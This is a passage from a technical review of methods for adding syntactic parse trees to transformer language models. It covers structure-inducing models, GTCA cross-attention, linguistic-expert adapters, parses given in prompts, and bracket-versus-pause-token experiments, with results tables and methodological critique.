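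### Trees that the model works out for itself

All these models learn from a parser's trees, which limits them to languages and kinds of text that have a good parser. Structure-inducing models learn without such trees; their architecture requires them to build some tree or graph, and training favours whichever structures help to predict words.

Shen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *StructFormer*, use a small network that gives every word a height and every gap between neighbouring words a distance. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then splitting each part in the same way, produces a constituency tree. The heights produce the dependency links. A word can reach across a gap only if its height is greater than the gap's distance, and its head word is the highest word within reach. These numbers would give the correct trees for the running sentence:

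| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | rattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Distance to the next word | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | |

*Cabinet* has height 5, which is greater than the gaps of 1, 2 and 4 to its left but less than the gap of 6 before *rattle*. The highest word it can reach is therefore *keys*. StructFormer turns these comparisons into probabilities and multiplies each attention value by the probability that the two words are linked. It reads the sentence in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words, so training on its errors also adjusts the heights and distances.

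*Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces GPST, a model that generates text from left to right. One part compares different ways of splitting a sentence into two-part phrases and learns which splits help to predict each word from the context on both sides. It passes the best tree to a second part, which learns to generate the sentence by alternately adding words and joining the last two phrases. Hu, Ji and colleagues trained GPST on up to 9 billion tokens of web text. The larger version scored 87.2 on tests of syntactic generalization (SG), against 83.0 for a GPT-2 of similar size, but the smaller version did slightly worse than its GPT-2 counterpart.

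They also found that useful trees are not necessarily grammatical. When they let the next-word prediction loss influence the choice of tree, the trees began to lean left, probably because such trees give the model more finished context at each step. Agreement with human annotation fell from an F1 of 57.5 to 42.5 (the maximum for trees made only of two-part phrases is 84.3), so they blocked that influence.

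### Whether induced trees are consistent

If an induced tree describes the grammar of English, a second training run on the same text should find much the same tree. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, tested this with StructFormer, GPST and UDGN, a relative of StructFormer with a recurrent parser. They trained each model three times on the same 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The trees differed considerably between runs for all three models. The differences show even in simple statistics:

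| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructFormer: words attached to the previous word | 48% | 39% | 32% |
| StructFormer: words attached to the next word | 32% | 47% | 51% |
| GPST: overlap with trees that always branch left | 16% | 30% | 40% |

Between 80% and 86% of StructFormer's links go to a neighbouring word, and the preferred direction changes between runs. Its head words matched a standard parser's for only 14% to 26% of words. Shen and colleagues had reported 46% for the original version, which had its parser in a different place and was trained and tested on *Wall Street Journal* text. Fewer than 7% of the graphs from StructFormer and UDGN were connected trees. GPST was closer to conventional grammar. In one run, its trees contained 55% of the phrases in a parser's trees, but only a third of the phrases in its trees were also in the parser's.

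Within a single run, the trees change little after the first tenth of training. The structure each model settles on depends partly on chance.

English is ambiguous, so some disagreement between runs might be reasonable. Arps and colleagues also trained the models on artificial strings of nested brackets, where every string has exactly one correct structure. With 64 kinds of bracket, GPST recovered about 88% of the phrases and gave similar trees in every run. UDGN found 72% to 84% of the links, but StructFormer found only 8%, so ambiguity cannot explain its failure.

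The induced structure did not improve overall grammar scores in English either. A plain transformer scored 76.3 on BLiMP, ahead of StructFormer (73.5), GPST (72.4) and UDGN (69.8), although GPST did better than the plain model on subject-verb agreement.

Induced trees are therefore too inconsistent to read as a grammar of English. They do describe the particular network, because they determine which words it links or which phrases it composes. GPST's tree for a sentence shows which phrases that copy of the model composed, but another copy trained on the same text may have composed different ones.

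## Adding parse trees to a language model that is already trained

Most models that generate a parse along with the text were trained on both from the start. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most research groups can afford, so they usually start with a trained one and try to add grammatical structure without degrading its existing abilities.

### Why changes to attention can damage a trained model

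Training fits each layer of a model to the vectors that the layers below normally produce. Suppose a head in BERT has nothing to contribute at *rattle*. It puts 0.90 of its attention on the end-of-text marker, as was common among the heads that Clark and colleagues examined, 0.06 on *keys* and 0.04 on the other words. A hard mask that allows only *keys* raises that weight from 0.06 to 1. The value vector of *keys* then enters the sum at almost 17 times its usual strength, so the layers above receive an input unlike those they were trained on.

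Further training can repair some of the damage, but it can also overwrite abilities that the new training data do not exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One common way to limit it is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to some of the matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{c}{r}\,UV$$

W is a frozen d × d matrix, U is d × r, V is r × d, and c is a fixed scaling constant. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has about 16.8 million entries, while U and V together have 131,072. U starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and deleting U and V restores the original model. LoRA restricts the form of the change but does not guarantee that the model will keep its old abilities. It also adds no grammatical information, so the parse has to enter the model some other way.

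### A gated side branch

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, by Gao, Wang and Ding, leaves the model's own attention unchanged. Its method, GTCA, adds a second attention step at every layer, in which each token attends to vectors for the phrases of a constituency tree. The model then adds the result to the token's hidden state.

A parser analyses all the text in advance and stores the trees, so the same input always gets the same tree. For each word or phrase u in the tree, GTCA averages the embeddings $e_i$ of the tokens it covers, S(u), and passes the average through a learned matrix and a normalization step:

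$$c_u=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(W_{h(u)}\cdot\frac{1}{|S(u)|}\sum_{i\in S(u)}e_i\Big)$$

There is one matrix for each height h(u). The deepest word in the tree has height 0, and each step towards the root adds 1. Layer 1 of the transformer reads the vectors at height 1, layer 2 those at height 2, and so on up to the root, which all the remaining layers share. A token may draw only on phrases that have already ended. These are the heights in the running sentence:

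| Height | Words and phrases | Available at *cabinet* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | the whole sentence | none |
| 3 | *The keys to the cabinet*; the verb phrase *rattle* | *The keys to the cabinet* |
| 2 | *The keys*; *to the cabinet*; the word *rattle* | *The keys*; *to the cabinet* |
| 1 | *The*; *keys*; *to*; *the cabinet* | all four |
| 0 | *the*; *cabinet* | both |

The model predicts the verb's form at *cabinet*. The vector for the whole subject is of limited help there because it averages *keys* and *cabinet* with equal weight, but layer 2 has a separate vector for *The keys*. From layer 4 upwards, the only vector is for the whole sentence, and only the last token can use it. In a short sentence, most of the branch's layers therefore have no phrase vector that the model can use to predict the verb.

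In this second attention step, which is called cross-attention, the queries come from the tokens and the keys and values come from the phrase vectors. The softmax always hands out all of the attention, even when no phrase is relevant, so GTCA gives each head a gate that can shrink its output. If $o^{(k)}_i$ is the output of head k at token i, and $\bar h_i$ is the token's normalized hidden state, the gate and the update are

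$$g^{(k)}_i=\sigma\big(w^{(k)}\cdot\bar h_i\big),\qquad h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha\,m_i\,W_O\big[g^{(1)}_i o^{(1)}_i;\ \dots;\ g^{(K)}_i o^{(K)}_i\big]$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and an input of −3 gives about 0.05. $W_O$ combines the K heads, and α, which is 0.15 in the finished model, sets the overall strength of the branch. Gao, Wang and Ding describe the gate as the model's confidence in using the structure, but this doesn't establish that gate values explain the model's behaviour. The gate's input is the token's hidden state, not the phrase vectors at that layer, so it can learn which kinds of token benefit from a parse but is unlikely to detect that a particular parse is wrong.

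The update mask $m_i$ is 1 or 0 for each token. GTCA is trained on multiple-choice questions, and the mask blocks updates to the answer options in the prompt so that the branch does not directly shift the model's preference among them.

Training has three stages:

1. LoRA adapts the model to multiple-choice questions, with the branch switched off (α = 0).
2. The model and its LoRA matrices stay frozen while the branch trains. Over the first tenth of this stage, α rises from 0 to 0.15.
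3. The branch and the LoRA matrices train together.

The original parameters never change, but the branch is large. It has 1.55 billion trainable parameters for a model of about 7 billion and 2.43 billion for one of about 8 billion. The LoRA matrices have about 0.01 billion. The method also needs finished text to parse, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than open-ended writing, which Gao, Wang and Ding did not test.

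### What GTCA gained

Gao, Wang and Ding applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two language models with public parameters. They trained on CLOTH, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions written by English teachers, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. They did not train on BLiMP. The scores are averages over five runs.

| BLiMP accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
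| Original model | 78.58 | 79.95 |
| LoRA only | 80.87 | 80.70 |
| LoRA and tree branch, trained together from the start | 80.27 | 80.36 |
| GTCA, three stages | 83.12 | 84.61 |

GTCA beats the original models by about 4.6 points, but some of that gain comes from the additional training. It beats the LoRA-only models, which trained for the same number of steps without trees, by 2.3 points on Qwen and 3.9 on Llama. This comparison slightly favours GTCA, because Gao, Wang and Ding chose α partly by its BLiMP score on validation data, and the LoRA-only models had no such setting to tune.

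The models in the third row of the table had the same trees and number of parameters as GTCA but were trained without the staged schedule. They did slightly worse than LoRA alone, so the trees and the large branch were not enough by themselves.

GTCA preserved the models' general ability. On MMLU, it scored 71.02 with Qwen and 54.97 with Llama, higher than both the original and the LoRA-only versions. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored highest of the three further-trained versions of each model.

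CoLA went the other way. Qwen's score for judging whether a sentence is acceptable fell from 59.71 to 56.59 (on a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect). It may seem odd that one grammar test improved while another got worse, but the two tests ask for different things. BLiMP involves no instructions, whereas in this version of CoLA a prompt asks the model to act as a linguist and output 1 or 0. The fall began before the branch was switched on, so training on multiple-choice questions is the likely cause:

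| Qwen-2.5-7B | BLiMP | MMLU | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80.86 | 70.12 | 53.31 |
| After stage 2 | 83.50 | 68.07 | 54.13 |
| After stage 3 (full GTCA) | 83.12 | 71.02 | 56.59 |
| Full GTCA without the gate | 81.68 | 69.80 | 55.04 |
| Full GTCA without the update mask | 83.12 | 70.50 | 55.68 |

Stage 2 produces the whole gain on BLiMP but lowers the MMLU score by two points, which stage 3 recovers. Removing the gate lowers the BLiMP score by 1.4 points. Removing the update mask doesn't change the BLiMP score and has very little effect on other results. A simple average also worked better than a learned one for building the phrase vectors, which scored 80.41 on BLiMP.

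Gao, Wang and Ding also tested whether the branch makes answers more stable. They reworded 1,000 CLOTH questions without changing the right answer, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. GTCA kept its answer on 98.3% of them, compared with 91.1% for LoRA alone and 94.2% for the version trained in a single stage. With typos and missing punctuation in MMLU questions, the figures were 89.0% for GTCA, 82.6% for LoRA alone and 84.4% for the single-stage version.

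Most of the remaining errors on BLiMP are in sentences where a question word has moved away from its usual place. The model still assigns a higher probability to *Kendra saw what Maria isn't hiding some ice cream* than to *Kendra saw some ice cream that Maria isn't hiding*. A plausible reason is that the parser's trees group words into phrases without marking the gap that *what* should fill.

A structural probe also recovered more of the dependency tree from GTCA's lower and upper layers than from the same layers of the original model. This is weak evidence that the model uses the tree, because the branch adds vectors computed from a parse to the hidden states the probe reads.

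### Corrupted trees, in training or at test

Gao, Wang and Ding also ran GTCA on Qwen with worse trees. Some came from a weak parser, the smallest version of the one they normally used. The others, the random and permuted trees, were corrupted versions of the normal parses.

| Trees | BLiMP | CLOTH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal parser | 83.12 | 83.98 | 71.02 |
| Weak parser | 78.25 | 80.66 | 67.33 |
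| Random | 74.36 | 70.52 | 64.58 |
| Permuted | 60.55 | 52.57 | 65.55 |

They conclude that the gains come from coherent structure and not from the additional parameters. Whether that follows depends on when they swapped the trees, which they do not report. Yoshida and colleagues and Nandi and colleagues trained with random structure, which tests whether correct trees produced the gain. If the model instead trained on good trees and was given bad ones only at test time, a drop in performance shows that it learned to rely on the trees. Almost any model would do worse if an input it relied on in training were replaced with noise, even if that input had never improved its performance.

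The scores suggest that the trees were permuted only at test time. CLOTH is one of the two training sets. The original Qwen scores 74.60 on it, and the model scores 83.71 after stage 1, before any trees are added. A model trained on permuted trees could have learned to close its gates and stay near 83.71. It is hard to believe that training on CLOTH would instead have lowered its CLOTH score to 52.57, far below the original Qwen's.

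On this reading, GTCA clearly uses its trees, and with even a somewhat weaker parser it scores lower on BLiMP than LoRA alone. Sachan and colleagues found the opposite with BERT, which learned to ignore imperfect parses. But the experiment does not settle whether grammar produced the gain of 2 to 4 points over LoRA. A branch with 1.55 billion parameters, trained in three stages, might have helped with any consistent grouping of words. Training the same branch on random trees would answer the question.

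### An earlier design with several kinds of structure

GTCA commits to one kind of tree and reads it at every layer. Li, Murray and Carenini (2023), in *Mixture-of-Linguistic-Experts Adapters for Improving and Interpreting Pre-trained Language Models*, let training choose the structure for each layer. They worked with BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, each with 12 layers. They froze the model and placed small trainable modules, called adapters, alongside the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Each layer starts with four adapters, or experts:

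- one for the dependency tree
- one for a DM semantic dependency graph
- one for a chain that links each word to its neighbours
- one with no links at all

The first three use graph convolution, which updates a word's vector from those of the words linked to it:

$$h_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_0h_i+\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}W_{r(i,j)}\,h_j\Big)$$

$N_i$ is the set of words linked to word i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_{r(i,j)}$ depends only on whether j is above or below i in the graph. In the dependency tree, the module combines the vector for *keys* with the average of three others, which come from its head word *rattle* and its dependents *The* and *cabinet*. The module does not use the labels on the links, so it cannot distinguish a subject from an object.

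Each expert in a layer has a learned importance score z, and the layer mixes the experts' outputs in proportions given by

$$g=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{z+\varepsilon}{\tau}\Big)$$

The random noise ε varies the mixture of experts during training. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, which shifts the mixture towards a single expert. Without noise, if one expert has a score of 1 and the other three have 0, its share rises from 0.29 to over 0.999. Li and colleagues then keep only one expert per layer and train again from the beginning. A graph expert has three times as many parameters as one without links, so they keep only the two highest-scoring graph experts in the whole model and use experts without links in the other ten layers.

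The baseline was UniPELT, which combines LoRA with two other ways of training a small number of parameters. It has about as many trainable parameters as the method it was compared with (1.4 million against 1.2 million). The scores are averages over eight GLUE tasks.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPELT | 83.51 | 84.88 | 87.72 |
| Linguistic experts | 83.60 | 85.07 | 87.85 |

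The average gains are tiny, between 0.09 and 0.19 points, and the results differed by dataset size. The experts did better on the four tasks with the most training data but 2 to 3 points worse on RTE, one of the smallest datasets. The largest single gain, from 90.50 to 93.03 on a question-answering task with BERT, is measured against scores that Li and colleagues copied from the UniPELT paper. They ran UniPELT themselves with the other two models, and the gain on the same task was 0.3 to 0.5 points.

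Li and colleagues also compared the automatic choice with simpler ones on RoBERTa. The automatic choice scored 94.27 on SST-2, compared with 92.04 for using the dependency-tree expert in every layer and 91.84 for a hand-designed order of experts. But the automatic version has graphs in only two layers, while the others have them in all twelve, so the comparison mainly shows that too many graphs hurt performance. The closest thing to a version without graphs is an ordinary adapter on BERT, which averaged 83.02 with about three quarters as many parameters.

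Training mostly placed the graph experts in the upper layers, whereas Riaz and colleagues and Bugliarello and Okazaki found that grammar helped most in the lowest layers. Their models learned with the grammar in place, so the upper layers could adapt to whatever the lower ones produced. The layers of a frozen model can't adapt, so a change near the bottom disturbs every layer above it. The scores are not a reliable guide to which structure a layer needs, because in the upper layers they were still fluctuating after 1,000 steps, with no expert clearly ahead.

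### Putting the parse in the prompt

A user can also give the parse as text to a model that follows instructions, without changing the model. *On the Continued Value of Universal Dependencies* (Li and Peng, 2026) compares this with two methods that involve training. The task is to decide whether an English sentence and one in another language mean the same thing when both contain nearly the same words. For example, *The Hudeasa is the tributary of the Bradu* might be paired with a German sentence that swaps the two rivers.

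One of the trained methods changes attention directly. It compares the grammatical position of each word in one sentence with that of each word in the other, puts the similarities into a table M, and multiplies the attention scores by 1 + γM. The strength γ is learned, and at γ = 0 the model is unchanged. Like other methods that multiply scores, this one has the opposite of the intended effect when a score is negative. It raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average, while fine-tuning a model to answer questions that came with a description of the parse raised it by 8.2 points.

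For the prompts, Li and Peng wrote the dependency tree either as a list of symbols or as plain sentences of the form "The nominal subject of *rattle* is *keys*". Llama 3.1 stayed near 50% with or without a parse. The two OpenAI models they tested responded very differently to the two formats. These are averages over six language pairs:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No parse | 76.5 | 81.2 |
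| Parse as symbols | 69.9 | 85.1 |
| Parse in plain sentences | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Plain sentences, relations shuffled | | 82.7 |

The last row is a control in which Li and Peng kept the plain sentences but shuffled the grammatical relations in them, so the descriptions were just as long but mostly wrong. They take the lower score as evidence that the syntax matters. However, the shuffled descriptions still gave 1.5 of the 2.2 points gained, and they did better than the correct ones for English and French. Most of the benefit of the plain sentences therefore seems to come from something other than the parse, perhaps from making the model go through each sentence word by word.

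## What injected grammar does to performance

Injected grammar could raise scores on tests of grammar, such as BLiMP and SG, and could help with ordinary tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering a question. Either benefit could persist in larger models trained on more text. Most of the experiments described so far test grammar in small models, so they are weak evidence about ordinary tasks or larger models. GiLT, for example, gained several points on SG with no improvement in perplexity, and Pratyush's mask left accuracy on film reviews unchanged.

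Wang and colleagues tested all three possibilities with syntactic language models. They trained models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, then tested them on grammar and on ordinary tasks.

### Twelve configurations and the pause-token controls

One of the twelve configurations reads plain text. The other eleven read text with constituency brackets, and they differ in how the brackets are written and in which tokens a head may attend to. These are the formats for the sentence *Keys rattle loudly*, along with two controls that contain no brackets:

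| Format | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Keys rattle loudly |
| Brackets | (S Keys (VP rattle loudly VP) S) |
| Double closing brackets | (S Keys (VP rattle loudly VP) VP) S) S) |
| Triple closing brackets | (S Keys (VP rattle loudly VP) VP) VP) S) S) S) |
| No opening brackets | Keys rattle loudly VP) S) |
| Merged closing brackets | (S Keys (VP rattle loudly ) |
| Shuffled brackets | (S VP) Keys (VP rattle S) loudly |
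| One pause | Keys *pause* rattle *pause* loudly |
| Two pauses | Keys *pause* *pause* rattle *pause* *pause* loudly |

Seven configurations combine plain text or one of the bracket formats with ordinary left-to-right attention. The other five use double closing brackets with some version of the Transformer Grammars mask. One of these has the full mask, and two keep the composition step, in which a closing bracket attends only to its own phrase, but let later tokens attend to the words inside finished phrases. In the last two, half the heads in each layer use the full mask and half use a looser one.

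Brackets give a model more computation as well as grammar. Every token passes through all the layers, and later words can attend to the vectors computed there, so a model could use the extra positions as working space even if the brackets meant nothing. Pause tokens test for this. A pause is a learned token with no linguistic content, inserted after every word. One pause per word doubles the length of the text, while ordinary brackets multiply it by about 2.5. Two pauses per word triple it, close to the factor of 3.2 for double closing brackets. The shuffled format keeps the word order and the number of brackets but puts the brackets in the wrong places.

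### Grammar and summaries in the smaller models

Wang and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on BBC News articles. XSum is a test of summarizing such articles, and its score here averages three measures of overlap with a human-written summary, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for 100 million parameters:

| Model | XSum | SG | BLiMP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.02 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 15.4 |
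| Brackets | 22.84 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 14.7 |
| Double closing brackets | 23.03 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 14.7 |
| Triple closing brackets | 22.43 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 14.8 |
| No opening brackets | 22.41 | 85.4 | 81.0* | 15.1 |
| Merged closing brackets | 22.70 | 78.3 | 81.4* | 14.7 |
| Shuffled brackets | 21.56 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 17.9 |
| Full mask | 20.15 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 16.4 |
| Composition, nothing hidden except second closing brackets | 21.91 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 14.7 |
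| Composition, nothing hidden | 22.12 | 78.7 | 83.6 | 14.7 |
| Half the heads with the full mask, half with composition only | 21.87 | 75.8 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Half the heads with the full mask, half ordinary | 22.16 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 14.5 |
| One pause | 22.38 | 75.1 | 70.9 | 14.9 |
| Two pauses | 22.25 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 15.1 |

*Provisional, because duplicate parses may have inflated the score.*

The gain on BLiMP comes from the grammar. Brackets add about 10 points, while pauses add at most 2 and shuffled brackets lower the score. Part of that drop may come from the test, because Wang and colleagues trained the shuffled-bracket model on text full of brackets but scored it the same way as the plain model.

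On SG, extra computation explains much more. Two pauses gain 7.2 points over plain text, and double closing brackets gain 9.7. Zhao and colleagues ran a different control on a smaller news corpus, giving every sentence the same kind of tree, branching either always left or always right. These models had as many brackets as a model with binary trees, but they scored 54.2 and 42.5 on SG, below plain text at 64.1. A model with real trees scored 73.1. Extra tokens therefore don't automatically help, and misleading brackets can lower performance.

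Brackets improve XSum scores only slightly, by 0.8 points at 100 million parameters and 0.5 at 500 million. A single pause token achieves nearly half of that gain in the smaller model and two thirds in the larger one. The bracketed models also have an advantage over the plain model because their input includes a parse of the article. Repeating the fine-tuning five times changed the scores by less than 0.1 on average, so the differences are probably not due to chance in fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues pretrained each model only once, and another pretraining run could give different results.

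The training data affect the results more than the table shows. The 100-million-parameter models read a stream of about 10 billion tokens in which many articles were repeated, some of them 64 times. The 500-million-parameter models read 0.8 billion tokens with the duplicates removed. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a set of 500-million-parameter models on the repetitive stream. In those models, brackets raised BLiMP from 64.7 to 76.1 but lowered SG from 71.1 to 63.1, so a gain on one grammar test doesn't guarantee a gain on another, even for the same design. With the cleaned data, brackets raised both scores.

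### Why the full mask hurts

The full Transformer Grammars mask gave the worst summaries at both model sizes. At 100 million parameters, it scored 20.15, almost two points below plain text and 2.9 points below a model with the same tokens but ordinary attention, which scored 23.03. At 500 million parameters, the gap between the masked model and the one with the same tokens was also 2.9 points.

Zhao and colleagues' paired models, described earlier, trace most of this harm to the step that hides a phrase's parts after composition. These are their scores on XSum and on a test of continuing everyday conversations, again measured by overlap with human-written text:

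| Model | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.8 | 10.4 |
| Brackets, ordinary attention | 20.9 | 11.0 |
| Composition, parts stay visible | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Composition, parts hidden | 18.1 | 9.2 |

As with the perplexity of whole documents, the likely reason is that names are hard to recover from a phrase's vector. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the hiding eliminated most of the loss, but their models still did worse than with ordinary attention. So the composition step also seems to hurt performance, at least for summaries.

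The masks improved BLiMP scores by up to 2 points over ordinary attention at 100 million parameters but had no advantage at 500 million. Mixing masked and ordinary heads gave the lowest perplexity at both sizes but worse summaries than ordinary attention alone. Bracketed text with ordinary attention is therefore the better general choice, and it is also simpler because it requires no change to the transformer.

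### One billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained only five models at the largest size, all with ordinary attention, on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They did not test structural masks at this size.

| | BLiMP, 100M | BLiMP, 500M | BLiMP, 1B | SG, 100M | SG, 500M | SG, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70.8 | 72.3 | 79.7 | 69.8 | 80.9 | 88.0 |
| Brackets | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 90.0 |
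| Double closing brackets | 81.5 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| One pause | 70.9 | 70.9 | 80.8 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 86.5 |
| Two pauses | 72.6 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

On BLiMP, the advantage of brackets over plain text falls from more than 10 points to about 2 as models get larger. The bracketed models score between 81 and 84 at every size, so the gap narrows because the plain models improve. These results don't show that size alone lets a model learn the grammar without brackets, because the largest models were also trained on about 125 times as much text as the middle ones, from a different source and with a different tokenizer.

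The bracketed models still lead on SG overall. They did better on sentences that mislead a reader at first and on clauses nested inside other clauses, but not on subject-verb agreement. The plain model got 50 of the 57 agreement items right (87.7%), against 49 (86.0%) for brackets and 46 (80.7%) for double closing brackets, and these differences may be chance. A plain model of this size no longer seems to need the tree for a sentence like *The keys to the cabinet rattle*.

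The ordinary tasks were eleven sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school science to everyday physical knowledge. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Average of 11 tasks | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 53.20 | 58.65 | 61.53 | 52.66 |
| Brackets | 53.56 | 63.85 | 54.10 | 52.53 |
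| Double closing brackets | 55.88 | 67.55 | 63.51 | 54.71 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 65.41 | 63.05 | 54.14 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 63.39 | 64.45 | 55.04 |

Double closing brackets beat plain text by 2.7 points, with statistically significant gains on five of the eleven tasks. But two pauses per word do about as well, so this is not good evidence that grammar helps with ordinary tasks. The brackets lead the pauses by 0.08 points, and the pauses are ahead if BoolQ is excluded. BoolQ is also a poor test at this level of ability. About 62% of its answers are *yes*, so the plain model would have scored higher by always answering *yes*.

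Ordinary brackets had the highest scores on both grammar tests, but they did barely better than plain text and much worse on HellaSwag. Whatever makes a model good at these grammar tests evidently helps little with the other tasks.

Wang and colleagues' scoring may also favour trees slightly. A parser analyses the question and every candidate answer in advance, and the model receives the resulting brackets, but the score counts only the probabilities of the words. An opening bracket can show what kind of phrase comes next, and the parser chose it after reading the whole answer. When Wang and colleagues also counted the brackets' probabilities on eight of the tasks, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for ordinary brackets and by 0.6 for double closing ones, though the 0.6-point drop could be chance. This possible advantage makes it more striking that pauses, which carry no information about the answer,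 tied with the trees.

### Earlier experiments on ordinary tasks

Earlier researchers worked mostly with trained models such as BERT and asked whether a parse adds anything to what the model has already learned. Sachan and colleagues found that it helped only when people had drawn the parse trees by hand. Their task, labelling who did what to whom, is also unusually favourable to parses, because annotators marked the roles on top of hand-drawn trees, so the trees partly reveal where each answer begins and ends.

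Sachan and colleagues also tried two other tasks and a second design, which processes BERT's output with a graph network instead of changing its attention. Neither design improved on BERT at finding and classifying names, even with human-annotated syntax trees. For identifying the relation between two names, they had only trees produced by a parser. The graph network raised the score from 77.1 to 77.4, while changing the attention lowered it to 72.5.

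The benefit of human-annotated trees in role labeling did not depend much on the model's size. The graph network improved the smaller BERT by 2.6 points, the larger BERT by 2.2, and the larger RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, by 2.0. So accurate trees contain useful information that these models lack, but human-annotated trees aren't available for new text.

Prange, Schneider and Kong (2022), in *Linguistic Frameworks Go Toe-to-Toe at Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling*, measured how much such trees could help predict words. They used *Wall Street Journal* sentences that annotators had analysed in seven ways, including dependency trees, constituency trees and several semantic graphs. For each word to be predicted, a small network computes scores from the nearby part of the graph, and the system adds these to GPT-2's scores before the softmax.

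GPT-2 alone had a perplexity of 59.3 on this text, and 45.9 after fine-tuning on similar sentences. Every kind of graph lowered it further. Universal Dependencies trees brought it to 32.7, and the best semantic graphs, in which a node can stand for a whole phrase, to 24.7. Graphs with phrases generally helped more than graphs that only link words.

These are upper limits on the benefit, because the graph contains information about the next word. In the running example, the system predicting *rattle* would already have a subject link from the missing word to *keys*. Prange and colleagues removed words and nodes that belong only to later text, but they kept links like this one. A model generating its own text would have to predict such links before using them, and would sometimes get them wrong.

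Another approach is to teach a model to parse and then discard the parser. Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on Universal Dependencies trees, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. The models became good parsers, linking more than 90% of English words to the correct head word. These are the effects on the other tasks:

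| Task | BERT | BERT after parsing | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| The same, with misleading word overlap | 53.3 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 92.4 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Questions about social situations | 60.7 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |

The only apparent benefit was BERT's 3.4-point gain on misleading sentence pairs, and RoBERTa got worse on the same test. Forgetting does not explain the poor results, because Glavaš and Vulić again found no significant gain when they froze the original parameters during the parsing stage.

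Glavaš and Vulić did find some gains in languages other than English. They trained a multilingual BERT to parse Turkish, fine-tuned it on English questions about social situations, and tested it on Turkish questions about cause and effect. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. But when they replaced parsing with predicting missing words in the same Turkish sentences, accuracy still reached 56.4%, so most of the gain came from training on more Turkish text. They suspect that the structure in a dependency tree differs from the structure these tasks require.

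Their control serves the same purpose as the pause tokens five years later. In both cases, a method that used grammar beat the unmodified model, but a simpler substitute without grammar achieved most or all of the gain.

Letting a model find its own phrases removes the need for a parser, but it has not worked much better. In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) studied a version of BERT that multiplies each attention weight by a learned probability that the two words belong to the same phrase. The phrases can only grow from one layer to the next. Ginn tested the model on detecting agreement errors after training it on sentences that didn't reveal whether a verb agrees with its subject or just the nearest noun.

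After pretraining, the tree model scored 66.7 and ordinary BERT 65.5 on test sentences where the two rules disagree. Without pretraining, BERT was ahead by 1.3 points. The tree model's largest advantage was 2.8 points, on very deeply nested sentences, where neither model did much better than guessing. Ginn also examined the phrases the tree model had learned. The model usually joined *the* to its noun before joining the noun to the verb, but it kept a relative clause together only about 5% of the time.

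### Lappin's judgment and the 2026 results

Lappin concluded in 2025 that injective hybrids, which put symbols inside the network, perform slightly better than ordinary models, and that the gains tend to shrink as the ordinary models get more training data. The evidence on transformers came from two papers. Lappin reports gains of 1% to 2% on most tasks for Bai and colleagues' Syntax-BERT, and a similar gain on familiar text for Sachan and colleagues' work. Lappin does not mention that the second gain required human-annotated trees. With a parser's trees, the gain in role labeling was about zero, so Sachan and colleagues' results support Lappin's conclusion more strongly than Lappin's summary suggests.

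On ordinary tasks, the results of Wang and colleagues agree with Lappin that the gains are small. Summarization improves by about one point or less, and the larger gain at 1 billion parameters disappears in a comparison with a model that uses pauses. But the 10-point gain on BLiMP, a test of grammar, is large, and neither pauses nor shuffled brackets reproduce it.

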